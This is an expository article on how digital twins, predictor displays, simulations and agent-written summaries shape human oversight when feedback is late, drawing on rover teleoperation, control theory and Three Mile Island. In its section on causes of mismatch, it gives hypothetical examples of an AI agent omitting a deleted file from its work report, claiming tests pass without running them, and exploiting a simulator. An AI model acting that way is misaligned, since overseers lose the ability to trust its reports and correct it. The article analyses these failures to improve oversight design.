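# How digital twins, simulations and summaries of an AI agent affect human oversight when feedback is late or incomplete

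## What overseers rely on when information is late or incomplete

Human oversight of a machine means a person watches what it does and can stop it, correct it or approve its next step. The machine may be a rover on the Moon or an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking its own actions, such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders. In both cases, the person often cannot see the machine's current state when making a decision. Radio signals take time, links drop out, and an agent that takes thousands of actions leaves more records than anyone will read. So people rely on substitutes, such as a computed estimate of the rover's current position, a test run in a simulation, or the agent's own summary of its work. The quality of their decisions depends on how closely the substitute matches the real system and whether they notice when it does not.

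### Overseers, agents and state

An overseer is a person who monitors an agent or machine and can stop, correct or approve what it does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the job into monitoring, which means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark over time, and intervening, which ranges from correcting one output to halting a process or retraining the system. They add that to intervene, the overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough causal influence for the action to have an effect. Poor information can undermine both, because an overseer working from outdated information may miss the moment to act or act too late to change anything. This is why having an overseer does not by itself make oversight reliable, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns.

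The state of a system is everything true of it now that matters for the decision, and no single sensor captures all of it. A rover's state is its position, heading, battery charge and the ground under its wheels. A software agent's state is the files it has changed, the messages it has sent, the programs it has left running, the permissions it holds and the action it will take next.

A supervisor lets the agent choose its actions and decides whether to step in, whereas a driver chooses each of the machine's movements. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists six functions of a supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience.

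Late information is a bigger problem for someone overseeing an AI agent than for someone driving a rover. A rover that receives no new commands will usually finish the ones it has and stop, but an agent keeps working. The driver also knows which commands are on their way because they sent them. The agent's overseer gave one instruction, perhaps an hour ago, and the agent has made every choice since. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a stream of very small, low-stakes actions that can together do severe harm, with no clear points at which to intervene.

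Many systems fall between the two. NASA designed VIPER, a rover for prospecting at the Moon's south pole, so that a driver on Earth picks a point a few metres ahead and the rover turns and drives there by itself.

### Delayed and degraded feedback

Delayed feedback accurately describes an earlier moment. Degraded feedback is missing, infrequent, compressed, noisy or filtered. Control engineers measure how often information arrives separately from how late it is. *Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks* (Baumann, Mager and colleagues, 2019) calls the time between measurements the update interval, and the time from a measurement to the corresponding action the end-to-end delay. A feed can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Video from the Moon may bring many frames a second, each more than a second old. An agent's progress report may arrive within milliseconds of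 being written but be the only update for ten minutes.

The acceptable delay in information depends on how fast the system changes. Baumann and colleagues mention a lighting control system for road tunnels that needs an update only every 30 seconds. They used intervals of 20 to 50 milliseconds for their own test machines, which were carts that balance upright poles.

Delay in controlling remote machines is usually measured as the round-trip time from sending a command to seeing its first effect. *Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026) notes that light alone takes about 2.56 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and gives an expected delay of 6 to 10 seconds for the lunar rover VIPER. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) traces delay to sensing, communication, processing and actuation, so even a machine in the next building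 can have a noticeable delay.

### Three kinds of state model

A state model is any twin, prediction, simulation or summary that an overseer consults in place of direct, current observation.

The VIPER rover's driving interface is a good example of a digital twin. *VERVE* (Wheeler, Allan and Gyorfi, 2025) describes a three-dimensional model of the rover that sits on a terrain map and moves as measurements arrive from the real rover. An ellipse around the model shows how uncertain its position is, and markers on the newest camera image show whether the rover or the camera has moved since the rover took it. The software also checks proposed paths for collisions before the driver commits to one. This comes close to the definition in the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), which describes a digital twin as a virtual counterpart of a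 particular system that takes in data from that system, can predict, and informs decisions, with information flowing in both directions. A predictor display is similar but narrower. It uses the commands already sent to draw where a machine should be now or soon.

A simulation does not have to track a particular real machine. NASA (2025) built one for its VIPER rover with lunar lighting, camera defects, terrain detail down to 4 centimetres and a model of wheel slip in loose soil that engineers tuned using physical tests. Engineers can use it to predict what would happen on a given slope without any data on where the real rover is. According to the National Academies, a digital twin differs from a simulation because data from the real system keep changing the model, and the model's output in turn affects what happens to the real system. For an AI agent, a simulation might be a mock office with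 invented e-mail and an invented bank account, where developers watch the agent before giving it access to real ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) raises the question, for all such simulations, of whether the agent learned the task or learned to exploit the simulator.

Of digital twins, simulations and summaries, the summary is the one most users of AI agents encounter. For example, a programming agent might work for an hour and then report in three lines that the bug is fixed, the tests pass and the change is live. This work report is the agent's own account of what it did and achieved. The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Some overseers read records of this kind. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors review the logs of students' conversations with an AI and give structured feedback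 on its answers. A work report is shorter than a trace because it leaves things out, and when the agent writes the report, the system under oversight chooses what to omit. How accurate such reports are is an empirical question.

### Carrying the last observation forward

Every prediction of the present follows the same recipe, which sailors know as dead reckoning. Take the last observation, and add the change that a model computes from the commands that have taken effect since. For a machine moving in a straight line at constant speed *v*, with an observation of age *a*:

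estimated position now = last observed position + *v* × *a*

NASA (2025) gives the VIPER rover's top speed as 0.2 metres per second, and a signal takes at least 2.56 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. When a picture appears on the driver's screen, it is 1.28 seconds old, and a rover at top speed has moved 0.26 metres since it was taken. A command sent immediately takes another 1.28 seconds to arrive, so the rover moves 0.51 metres unseen between the picture and the first moment the driver can influence it.

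The commands the driver sent during the last 2.56 seconds will govern the vehicle's motion over that half metre, so a computer on Earth can queue them and add up their effects. Cardinaels and colleagues' simulator does this. It timestamps each key press, holds it for 2.56 seconds, and meanwhile uses the queue to draw the path ahead.

That path assumes the wheels never slip. Suppose the real wheels lose 10% of their motion in loose soil (an illustrative figure). The model then moves the rover 51 centimetres while the real rover covers 46, an error of 5 centimetres. This is minor for a rover with wheels half a metre across, but the error grows by 2 centimetres every second until a new observation arrives. NASA lists communication blackouts among the conditions VIPER has to survive. After a 30-second outage, the model estimates that the rover has travelled 6 metres when it has travelled 5.4,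 an error of 60 centimetres, which is more than a wheel's diameter.

Errors in direction grow faster than that. Cardinaels and colleagues compute a robot's turning rate as the difference between its right and left wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels. If the wheels are 1.7 metres apart and only the left side slips, by 10%, a rover that should go straight drifts less than a centimetre sideways in 2.56 seconds, but about a metre in 30 seconds. A display that looks reliable during an ordinary 2.56-second delay can therefore be badly wrong after a 30-second outage.

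When a measurement arrives late, the software has to compare it with the model's estimate for the moment the measurement was taken. In the lunar example, comparing it with the present estimate would make the 26 centimetres of ordinary travel since the picture look like an error. *Localization of Internet-based Mobile Robot* (2017) uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for blending a model's prediction with noisy measurements. The filter compares the measurement with the earlier estimate and then uses the difference to correct the present one.

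As another illustration, a software agent that acts every 5 seconds and reports every 10 minutes takes 120 actions between reports. The method used for the rover requires a last observation and a list of commands, but here the overseer has no such list. The overseer gives one instruction, such as "Clean up the shared folder", and the agent chooses the 120 steps. To estimate what has happened since the last report, the overseer has to guess what the agent would choose, which is much harder than multiplying a speed by a time. Errors also build up less smoothly than they do for the rover. If one action in a hundred goes wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong action between two reports is about 70%, and that action could be as minor as misnaming a file or as serious as deleting an archive.

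### Five causes of mismatch

A mismatch is any difference between the state model and the real system. Sorting mismatches by cause helps because a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

- Wrong parameters. The model has the right form with a wrong number in it, such as a slip of 2% where the soil produces 10%. The National Academies use "parameter" for attributes like geometry, material properties and outside conditions, and "state" for the quantities the model solves for, though they grant that the two can blur. Calibration against measurements is the usual cure.

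- A missing mechanism. Nothing in the model corresponds to the thing that causes the error. The path display without wheel slip is one case. A mock mail server that never rejects a message is another, since an agent that passes every test there will meet its first rejection in real use. People can hide such a gap by adjusting the numbers they do have: lowering the rover's assumed speed to 0.18 metres per second gives the right answer on loose soil and a wrong one on rock.

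- Stale data. The model may be perfect, but its input is old. A rehearsal on last month's copy of a customer database has this fault, and so does any display during an outage.

- Omission. Everything in the summary is true, and something that would have changed the decision is absent. The agent lists the eleven files it edited and leaves out the one it deleted.

- False report. A statement was untrue when the overseer received it and untrue of any earlier moment as well. The agent reports that the tests pass when it never ran them, or a jammed sensor shows an open valve as closed. Deceit is one possible explanation among several.

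The rover's 60-centimetre error has two causes. The model leaves out slip, which adds 2 centimetres of error a second, and the data is 30 seconds old. Fresher data would reduce the error even if nobody added slip to the model. But it does little against omissions or false reports, because an agent that leaves the deleted file out of a report every ten minutes can also leave it out of a report every minute. In those cases the overseer needs another source, either the trace or, preferably, the folder itself.

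A twin that matches the real system can also become inaccurate over time. In the definition the National Academies adopt, validation establishes how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. They argue that a twin may need continual validation because the real system, the sensors and the decisions at stake all change. Wheels wear down, for example. Replacing the language model behind an agent is the same kind of change, and simulation results from before the replacement describe the old agent.

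### When an intervention takes effect

An intervention takes effect only after the observation has arrived, the overseer has decided what to do, and the command has reached the system, which may have changed by then. *Predictor-based networked control under uncertain transmission delays* (2015), which concerns automatic controllers, treats the measurement and command delays separately and has the predictor look ahead by their sum. The controller can calculate a measurement's delay once it arrives but cannot calculate a command's delay in advance, so any unknown variation in the command delay makes the prediction inexact.

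A human overseer's thinking time adds to the delay. If the lunar driver needs 3 seconds to decide, the total delay is 5.56 seconds and the rover travels 1.1 metres, so a command to stop for a rock pictured one metre ahead arrives too late. With VIPER's round trip of 6 to 10 seconds and the same 3 seconds of thought, the rover travels 1.8 to 2.6 metres at top speed.

VIPER's procedure largely avoids the need to react to late feedback during a drive. The driver first takes a stereo picture, which shows the ground out to 8 metres according to NASA's figures, and then commands a drive of about 4.5 metres, so each leg can end on ground the driver has already examined. This slows the rover. Wheeler and colleagues put a complete step at about five minutes, so a 4.5-metre leg averages 1.5 centimetres per second.

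Nearly all of the software agent's feedback delay comes from waiting rather than transmission. Suppose the agent makes a mistake just after sending a report. The overseer learns of it ten minutes later at the earliest, spends two minutes reading and deciding, and sends a stop command that the agent picks up at its next step. By then the agent has taken about 145 more actions. If the mistake was a payment or a published message, stopping does not undo it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail in such cases, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking only after an irreversible step as notification rather than control.

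Overseers can make the agent wait for approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, and for software that lets the agent continue any work that does not depend on the held action. The overseer can then take time to decide without the agent going further on the held branch. Requiring approval at every step is unworkable, since the agent in the example would ask 120 times in ten minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly reserves human decisions for defined points, which developers and deployers choose based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and adds live monitoring and batch review. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* goes further, arguing that approval provides no oversight at all when people give it routinely.

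Overseers can also act before the agent starts, by restricting which folders it can open or how much it can spend. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* takes up this approach for agents too fast for anyone to follow live. A limit set in advance applies as soon as the agent reaches it, without waiting for a message to or from the overseer. But the person setting it has to foresee what the agent might do, often from a simulation. If the agent has to ask for confirmation, the overseer relies on the prompt's description of the action. If the prompt reads "delete 40 unused files" and one of them is the only backup, the overseer could approve the deletion even with unlimited time to decide.

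## Delayed remote control and the first predictor displays, 1960s to 1990s

In the early 1960s William Ferrell, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his supervisor Thomas Sheridan began to measure how well people can control a mechanical arm when they see its movements after a delay. In their experiments, and in most of those that engineers ran over the next thirty years, the participants were operators rather than overseers, so the results are evidence about remote control. They matter for oversight because operators and overseers who receive information late must both choose between waiting for true information and acting on a prediction.

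### Move and wait

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) timed people on a simple manipulation task. They concluded that, under certain circumstances, measurements made without delay can be used to predict how long a task will take with delay. For his doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1964) used a "minimal manipulator", a device that moved in two directions and could grasp.

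Most operators settled on the same method, which engineers call move-and-wait. They made a movement without watching for its result, stopped, waited one round-trip delay for the view to catch up, then made the next movement.

An operator who steers continuously corrects the error on the screen, which is several seconds old. Penin and Matsumoto (2002), in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, a survey for Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, explain that when the delay reaches half a cycle of the motion, the motion has reversed by the time the operator responds. A correction meant to reduce the error then adds to it, and if the operator corrects strongly enough, the swings grow. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, this can happen with any back-and-forth motion that repeats every 7 seconds. Stopping avoids this because the operator no longer sends the arm corrections based on old errors, and once nothing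 has moved for a full round trip, the delayed picture accurately shows the present.

The method also makes completion time predictable. According to Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Ferrell needed only three numbers: the delay, the completion time without delay, and the number of separate movements the task requires when there is no delay. If each movement costs one full wait, then in the simplest form

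completion time with delay = completion time without delay + *N* × *T*

where *N* is the number of waits and *T* is the round-trip delay. Suppose a task takes 15 seconds without delay and needs eight movements. With a delay of 3 seconds it takes 15 + 8 × 3 = 39 seconds, and the operator spends most of that time sitting still.

Ferrell's device was so simple that the rule might not have applied to a real arm. Black, also a student of Sheridan's, tested it on a manipulator that copied the operator's arm and hand in all six directions of movement and rotation. He created the delay by threading one videotape through two recorders. The first recorded the camera picture, and the second played it back from a head 26.25 inches further along, which the tape reached in 3.5 seconds at 7.5 inches per second. Black hung curtains around the operator and played white noise into the headphones so that the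 operator couldn't hear an object fall before seeing it.

Three people did an easier and a harder version of three tasks: stacking blocks, moving a peg from one hole to another, and lowering a plate with a hole in it over a peg. With delay, completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. Black also timed the parts of each task separately and found that delay consistently increased the share of time spent on final positioning, where precision matters most. Carrying a block across the table takes one or two movements, but fitting a half-inch peg into a hole an eighth of an inch wider takes a series of small ones, each followed by a wait. The sample was small, though the same pattern had already appeared in Ferrell's experiments on different equipment.

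All of these tasks used stationary objects, whereas a moving target keeps moving during the delay. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, Adams (1961) had people at Stanford follow a target whose motion combined four waves, the fastest repeating 16 times a minute. Hall (2004), in *Model Following Control Strategies and Human Interface Techniques*, gives figures from Adams's work on steering a vehicle. Highly trained operators were off course 2% of the time with no delay, 15% with a half-second delay and 75% with a two-second delay, at which point Adams considered the vehicle uncontrollable.

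In a later experiment on remote surgery, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, participants who could set their own pace began to move and pause when the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds. This took longer but preserved their accuracy. When the experimenters imposed the pace, accuracy got substantially worse, and some participants could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. The delay at which continuous control breaks down seems to depend on the task, since Penin and Matsumoto cite experiments by Ferrell and his co-workers in which 0.3 seconds was already too long.

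Move-and-wait therefore stays accurate only while the remote scene does not change. An approval prompt has a similar effect because it pauses the work awaiting approval. An overseer who reads reports while the agent keeps working is in a situation closer to that of Adams's drivers.

### Why delay led to supervisory control

Distance and relay equipment determine *T* in the formula above, so the operator can do little to change it. *N* is easier to change because it depends on how much of the task each command covers. If the arm can carry out "grasp the block" by itself, using its own sensors to reach it, the operator waits once for the outcome instead of after every small movement. In the 39-second example, replacing the eight movements with two commands, "grasp" and "place", would cut the waiting from 24 seconds to 6.

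Ferrell and Sheridan set out this arrangement in 1967 and called it supervisory control. As Penin and Matsumoto describe it, the control loop moves to the remote site, and the person watches it run, changes its objectives and occasionally steps in to solve problems. The remote machine makes the fast corrections because it receives feedback on them almost immediately, while the person makes the decisions that can wait a few seconds or minutes.

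Automatic control at the remote site could save time, but it also allowed faster reactions. A gripper that starts to lose its hold has to tighten within a fraction of a second, and no operator on Earth can react that fast to something on the Moon. Ferrell and Sheridan saw an advantage even on links with no delay, because a machine sometimes has to react faster than a distant person can to avoid a collision or a dropped object. After thirty years of such work, Sheridan (1993), in *Space teleoperation through time delay*, listed options that ranged from an arm switching to a yielding, spring-like mode when it touches something to an arm carrying out larger parts of the task automatically.

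Supervisory control also changes what the operator needs to know. An operator who directs each movement needs to see where the arm is, while one who sets goals needs to know whether the machine reached them and what it did on its own along the way. Penin and Matsumoto give an early example of how an operator can lack this knowledge. In nearly all the systems they surveyed, the remote arm yields a little on contact, which reduces forces and saves time, but an operator who is not fully aware of this feature can be confused when the arm doesn't end up in the commanded position.

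### How a predictor display works

Supervisory control needs a machine that can do something useful by itself, and few machines of the 1960s could. With a predictor display, the person still controls each movement, and the display calculates what the delayed picture does not yet show.

The idea is older than Ferrell's experiments. Hall traces it to a 1953 proposal by Ziebolz and Paynter for automatic controllers, in which a computer would run a model of an industrial process much faster than the process itself to show where it was heading. Charles Kelley applied the idea to submarines a few years later. Submarines respond to their controls so slowly that the effect on the helmsman is much like that of a transmission delay. Novices with a predictor soon steered at least as well as highly skilled operators using standard instruments.

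In 1964, Arnold and Braisted set the prediction for lunar driving exactly one round-trip delay ahead. Their operators controlled Adams's vehicle with a 2.6-second delay at about 7 feet per second, more than twice the speed at which Adams had found it uncontrollable. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, tested such a predictor with thirty people at 2 to 5 miles per hour, on flat ground and with the vehicle rolling and pitching.

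By the 1980s computers could draw the prediction directly onto the video. Sheridan (1984), in *Review of Teleoperator Research*, describes the version built at MIT, which works as follows:

1. The operator moves the control handle. The computer sends the command to the remote arm and, at the same moment, to a model of the arm at the operator's station.
2. The model responds immediately. The computer draws it as a line figure on top of the video, where the real arm is still in its old position.
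3. After the one-way delay, the command reaches the real arm, which makes the same movement.
4. After the full round trip, video of that movement reaches the operator. If the operator has sent nothing in the meantime, the arm in the video comes to rest exactly under the line figure.

If the round-trip delay is 3 seconds, half in each direction, the line figure shows where the real arm will be in 1.5 seconds and where the video will show it in 3 seconds. The system sends the video as complete snapshots, so every part of a picture shows the same moment. Otherwise, a picture could show one half of the arm at an earlier moment than the other, and no single drawing would match both halves.

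When the operator pauses, the display also tests the model, since any gap that remains after a full round trip is a mismatch. While the arm is moving, the late video always creates a gap, and the operator cannot easily tell how much of it comes from delay and how much from a wrong model. A computer can separate the two by checking each picture against the model's earlier estimate, as the Kalman filter does, but Hall notes that this becomes difficult when the delay is unknown or keeps changing.

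### What early predictor displays gained

Sheridan reports that the display reliably reduced completion times by "50-150 percent" with delays of 1 to 3 seconds, but no time can fall by more than 100%. Hall describes what appears to be the same result, from a 1984 study by Noyes, as improving performance by 50% to 150%. If performance means speed, completion times fell by about 33% to 60%. Noyes had people drop blocks into a bin, with a time penalty for each miss, and trace a set path.

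Later figures vary with the task. In 1985, Mar tested a predictor on a three-dimensional task with delays of up to 5 seconds and found a saving of only 15% to 20%. The operators still moved and waited, but they waited less often and covered more distance with each movement. The predictor lowered *N*, as supervisory control does, but without giving the machine any autonomy.

Matsumoto's 1992 experiments in Japan used delays of up to 8 seconds. Without a predictor, each extra second of delay added about 22 seconds to the task of picking up and placing objects, which implies about 22 waits by Ferrell's rule. With a predictor, the task took only 40% to 60% longer than it did with no delay. But the predictor's drawing was too imprecise to help much with inserting something into a hole, the kind of work Black had found was slowed most by delay.

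The type of prediction also matters. Some early designs extended the vehicle's recent motion without modelling the vehicle. In 1991, Cheng compared this method with a model of the vehicle and its cable, using a simulated submersible towed by 1,200 metres of cable. For predictions ten minutes ahead, extending recent motion gave an error of about 200 metres, while the model gave an error of 15 metres.

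In the 1960s McCoy and Frost used a predictor in a way closer to testing in simulation. In a simulated spacecraft rendezvous, operators could try commands on the model and see the result before sending anything. They used 7% to 24% less fuel than with a predictor that only followed live commands. Operators can discard a bad plan after rehearsing it, but when a predictor follows live commands, the real vehicle is already due to carry out whatever it shows.

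### The phantom robot at JPL

*The phantom robot* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1990) replaced the line figure with a realistic picture. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), NASA's centre for robotic spacecraft, the researchers laid a detailed computer-generated image of a PUMA, a common industrial arm, over the camera's view of the real one. They calibrated the camera so that the drawn and filmed arms would match in size and angle. The operator moved this phantom without delay, and the real arm followed later. *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay* (Bejczy, Kim and Venema, 1992) adds that the shading and perspective of the graphics help the operator judge depth.

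The experiment was preliminary and used a very simple tapping task. With long delays, the phantom significantly improved performance during free motion, when the arm was not touching anything. The team concluded that general three-dimensional work would probably need two camera views or a stereoscopic display.

Operators need a second view because a single picture does not show distance along the line of sight. A phantom gripper can cover the image of a block while the real gripper is on course to close several centimetres in front of the block. The operator sees what looks like a perfect grasp and learns only after the round-trip delay that the arm has missed.

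Free motion is also the easiest case for a predictor. An arm in empty space goes where its commands send it, so a model of the arm is enough to predict its motion. Once the arm touches an object, its motion also depends on the object's weight, stiffness and exact position, so later engineers added models of contact forces. The JPL display predicted only the robot's motion and showed it against a static image of the task. If the real arm knocked a block over, the block in the picture would stay upright until new video arrived.

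Penin and Matsumoto list further reasons why a drawn arm may not match the real one in space. Designers make space manipulators light to save launch weight, so the arms bend. Their joints have play, and heating and cooling distort the arms. The true position of the hand can therefore differ significantly from the position a computer calculates from the joint sensors.

Overlaying the model on the video makes such errors visible, but a close match is hard to maintain from every camera angle, and operators find a poor match stressful. By 2002, according to Penin and Matsumoto, almost all recent systems used two separate screens, one for the predicted graphics and one for the delayed video. Operators worked from the graphics and consulted the video for detail. Separate screens spare operators the stress of a poor overlay, but operators then have to compare the two screens to notice a mismatch.

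### ROTEX in orbit, 1993

In April and May 1993, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested prediction combined with local autonomy on ROTEX, a robot in the Spacelab laboratory aboard the space shuttle Columbia. DLR's *ROTEX (1988–1993)* gives the communication delay as 5 to 7 seconds. Little of this delay came from distance. Penin and Matsumoto put the minimum round trip to low Earth orbit at about 0.4 seconds and attribute the rest to data processing on the satellite and in relay stations.

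ROTEX was a small six-axis arm in a laboratory rack. Its gripper carried force sensors, touch sensors, nine laser range finders and a tiny pair of stereo cameras. It assembled a truss, connected and disconnected a replaceable unit with a bayonet fitting, and caught an object floating free in the work cell. DLR tried several ways of controlling it:

- The robot ran a program prepared on the ground.
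- An astronaut on board steered it by stereo television.
- An operator on the ground steered it with predictive graphics.
- People on the ground demonstrated a task in a simulated world that included simulated sensor readings, and the robot later carried it out in orbit using its real sensors.

In the last of these, the task could still succeed when the simulation differed slightly from the real rack. The demonstration gave the robot a sensor pattern to look for, and the robot corrected its own position until it found the pattern. Hirzinger (1993), in *ROTEX*, credits the experiment's success to the gripper's sensors, this sharing of control between ground and robot, and the predictive graphics.

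The catch of the floating object attracted the most attention. DLR calls it autonomous but also states that the control loop ran through the ground station. Fagerer (1994) describes a combined human and robotic team on the ground, in which scientists made decisions and handled remote manual control while computers analysed the video, predicted the object's state and carried out a fully automatic grasp. The computers directing the catch were therefore on Earth and worked from pictures several seconds old.

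They could do this because an object that drifts with nothing touching it keeps a constant speed and direction, which is the easiest case for dead reckoning. Penin and Matsumoto cite ROTEX as a case where such estimates are feasible, but warn that they become much harder once the robot and object are in contact. ROTEX showed that the combination could work in space. It was not a controlled comparison, so one cannot tell from it how much the graphics contributed and how much the gripper's own sensors did.

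### The Smith predictor

Control engineers had already worked out how a prediction affects a control loop with a delay, and what happens when the prediction is wrong. In 1957 Otto Smith proposed a controller for industrial processes with long delays. It works much like a predictor display with an automatic controller in place of the operator.

In the derivation, *r* is the target, *u* is the command and *y* is the measured result. The controller *C*, the real system without its delay *G* (which engineers call the plant) and the model of that system *M* each convert an input signal into an output signal. The true delay is *T* seconds and the modelled delay is *T'*. A delay of *T* seconds multiplies a signal by exp(−*sT*), where *s* is the variable engineers use to describe how quickly signals change.

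The measured result is the real system's response to the command, after the delay:

*y* = *G* exp(−*sT*) *u*

An ordinary controller acts on the difference between *r* and *y*. Smith's controller subtracts two other quantities from the target. One is *Mu*, the model's prediction with no delay. The other is the difference between the measurement that has just arrived and what the model expected to arrive at that moment:

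*u* = *C* [*r* − *Mu* − (*y* − *M* exp(−*sT'*) *u*)]

Substituting for *y* and gathering the terms in *u* gives

*u* [1 + *CM* + *C*(*G* exp(−*sT*) − *M* exp(−*sT'*))] = *Cr*

and therefore

*y* / *r* = *CG* exp(−*sT*) / [1 + *CM* + *C*(*G* exp(−*sT*) − *M* exp(−*sT'*))]

The loop's stability depends on the denominator, because the values of *s* that make it zero determine whether disturbances die away or grow. If the model is perfect, then *M* = *G* and *T'* = *T*, so the last term is zero and the denominator becomes 1 + *CG*, the same as in a loop with no delay. The delay remains only in the numerator, where it makes the result late without making it unstable. An ordinary controller on the same system has the denominator 1 + *CG* exp(−*sT*), with the delay inside the loop.

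If the model is wrong, the last term comes back and brings delayed feedback with it. The controller receives late news of an error that its own model produced, and corrects for it as if something had happened to the real system. Suppose that only the delay is wrong. For a signal that oscillates at frequency ω, the size of the bracket in the last term is then proportional to

2 |sin(ω(*T* − *T'*)/2)|

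This is close to zero for slow signals and reaches its maximum when the error in the delay equals half a cycle. A slow controller can therefore tolerate a timing error that would make a fast one oscillate. For very slow signals, both exponentials approach 1 and the denominator becomes 1 + *CG*, which contains the real system instead of the model, so feedback eventually corrects for a wrong model if the loop stays stable long enough.

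*Predictive Control*, a textbook chapter, works through an example in which the system's own response time is one unit. With a perfect model, the response to a new target has the same shape whether the delay is 1 unit or 8. But with a delay of 2, the loop becomes unstable if the true delay is 27% longer than the modelled one, and with a delay of 8, 7% is enough. The permitted error is about 0.55 units of time in both cases, so the designer has to know a longer delay to within a smaller percentage.

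The same chapter gives two further limits. The basic predictor cannot control a system that is unstable on its own, such as a balanced pole. And when something outside disturbs the system, it behaves for one full delay exactly as if it had no controller. The predictor accounts only for its own commands. A predictor display likewise can show where the steering will take a rover, but not that a rock has just rolled into its path.

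Wrong parameters also make the combined system more complicated. Hajdu and Insperger (2013), in *Time Domain Analysis of the Smith Predictor in Case of Parameter Uncertainties*, show that the closed loop then has twice as many dimensions as the system it controls. Engineers have to follow the model's state and the real state separately, because the two move together only when the model is perfect.

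*Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes two separate limits that delay places on an operator, and supports the analysis with a tracking experiment. The first is that the machine carries out each command late. The second is that the operator can correct errors only so quickly without causing oscillation. Predictive displays compensate for the first limit. The usual remedy for the second is to slow the control loop, for example by filtering the feedback signals, and the paper proposes a control handle that physically resists hasty movements.

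### Operators with an imperfect model

A person who uses a predictor display relies on two models, one in the computer and one in their own head, and either can be wrong. Van De Vegte, Milgram and Kwong (1990), in *Teleoperator control models*, represented both mathematically by extending the optimal control model. This theory treats an experienced operator as someone who continuously controls a system as well as possible despite random disturbances. Its basic form assumes that the operator understands the system perfectly. Van De Vegte and colleagues let the operator's understanding differ from the real system and calculated how the difference affects performance. They also added a way to calculate performance with a predictor display.

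They then compared the calculations with experiments on a simulated untethered submersible, and judged that the extended model "holds promise" as a design tool. Such a tool would let engineers estimate how much a given misunderstanding would hurt performance before they built a display. But the theory describes continuous control, which Ferrell's operators gave up when the delay was long, so it fits best when delays are short or the predictor is good enough that the operator keeps moving.

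Experiments with inaccurate displays gave mixed results. Lane (2000), as summarised by Hall, tested a command display, which is similar to a predictor. It showed the operator an ideal arm, and a controller on the remote machine had to make the real arm follow. Lane deliberately added constant and random errors to the displayed position. Operators still did better with the faulty display than with none, but the benefit shrank as the errors grew.

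Hall then tested a command display with people who steered a simulated underwater vehicle through a course of hoops. With a delay of 1.25 seconds, the display made them faster and more accurate, even when the vehicle's controller used an inaccurate model. With no delay, the same display made them slower and less accurate. Hall suspects that small differences between the ideal vehicle on the display and the real one confused them. When the live view is already current, the ideal vehicle adds error and gives the operator no information they lack.

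Penin and Matsumoto describe a paradox in all predictor displays, the Roseborough Dilemma. If the model is poor, commands that look right on the screen can fail or press too hard on something at the remote site. If the model is almost perfect, engineers could program the task in advance, without an operator. Penin and Matsumoto answer that no model is perfect in practice. The display offers approximate cues until the real information arrives, and the remote arm absorbs the remaining difference by yielding. This works as long as the errors are small enough to absorb and the operator still looks at the delayed video.

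There is some evidence that a prediction can also help people notice when the real system has changed. In 1971 Kelley and Prosin displayed a vehicle's actual path together with the path a model predicted, and then altered the vehicle's behaviour without warning. When the two paths separated, the operator could see that something had changed and adjust the model by hand. In Hall's account of the results, the predictor did not reduce the average time operators took to detect gross failures, but they coped much better afterwards. They kept some control in about half the cases with the predictor, but almost always lost control without it. They also noticed small changes much sooner with the predictor and judged their size more accurately.

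## Supervising automation through status displays, 1979 to the 2010s

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania opened to release excess pressure and then failed to close. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the loss severely damaged the reactor core.

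Like a predictor display, the light showed what the valve should be doing given the last command. But no instrument on the panel measured the valve's position, so no later reading would correct the light the way delayed video corrects a predictor.

Automatic systems had stopped the turbine and the reactor and started the emergency pumps within seconds, which left the crew to oversee those systems and judge whether they were responding correctly.

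### What the operators inferred

The valve was on the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole cooling system held. During the accident the level rose while the system was losing water. At first it rose because the emergency pumps were adding water and the water already there was heating up and expanding. At about the sixth minute, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser.

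The operators had learned in training not to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. Within about five minutes they had cut the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity. The loss averaged about 320 gallons a minute, less than a third of the pumps' full flow. Investigators concluded that full flow would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open.

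Several other readings conflicted with the light. One emergency procedure listed 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and instruments recorded up to 285°F. But a slight leak had kept that pipe close to 200°F for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, expected it to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened. About ten minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the containment building. It was one of more than 100 alarms, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than two hours behind and jammed at one point.

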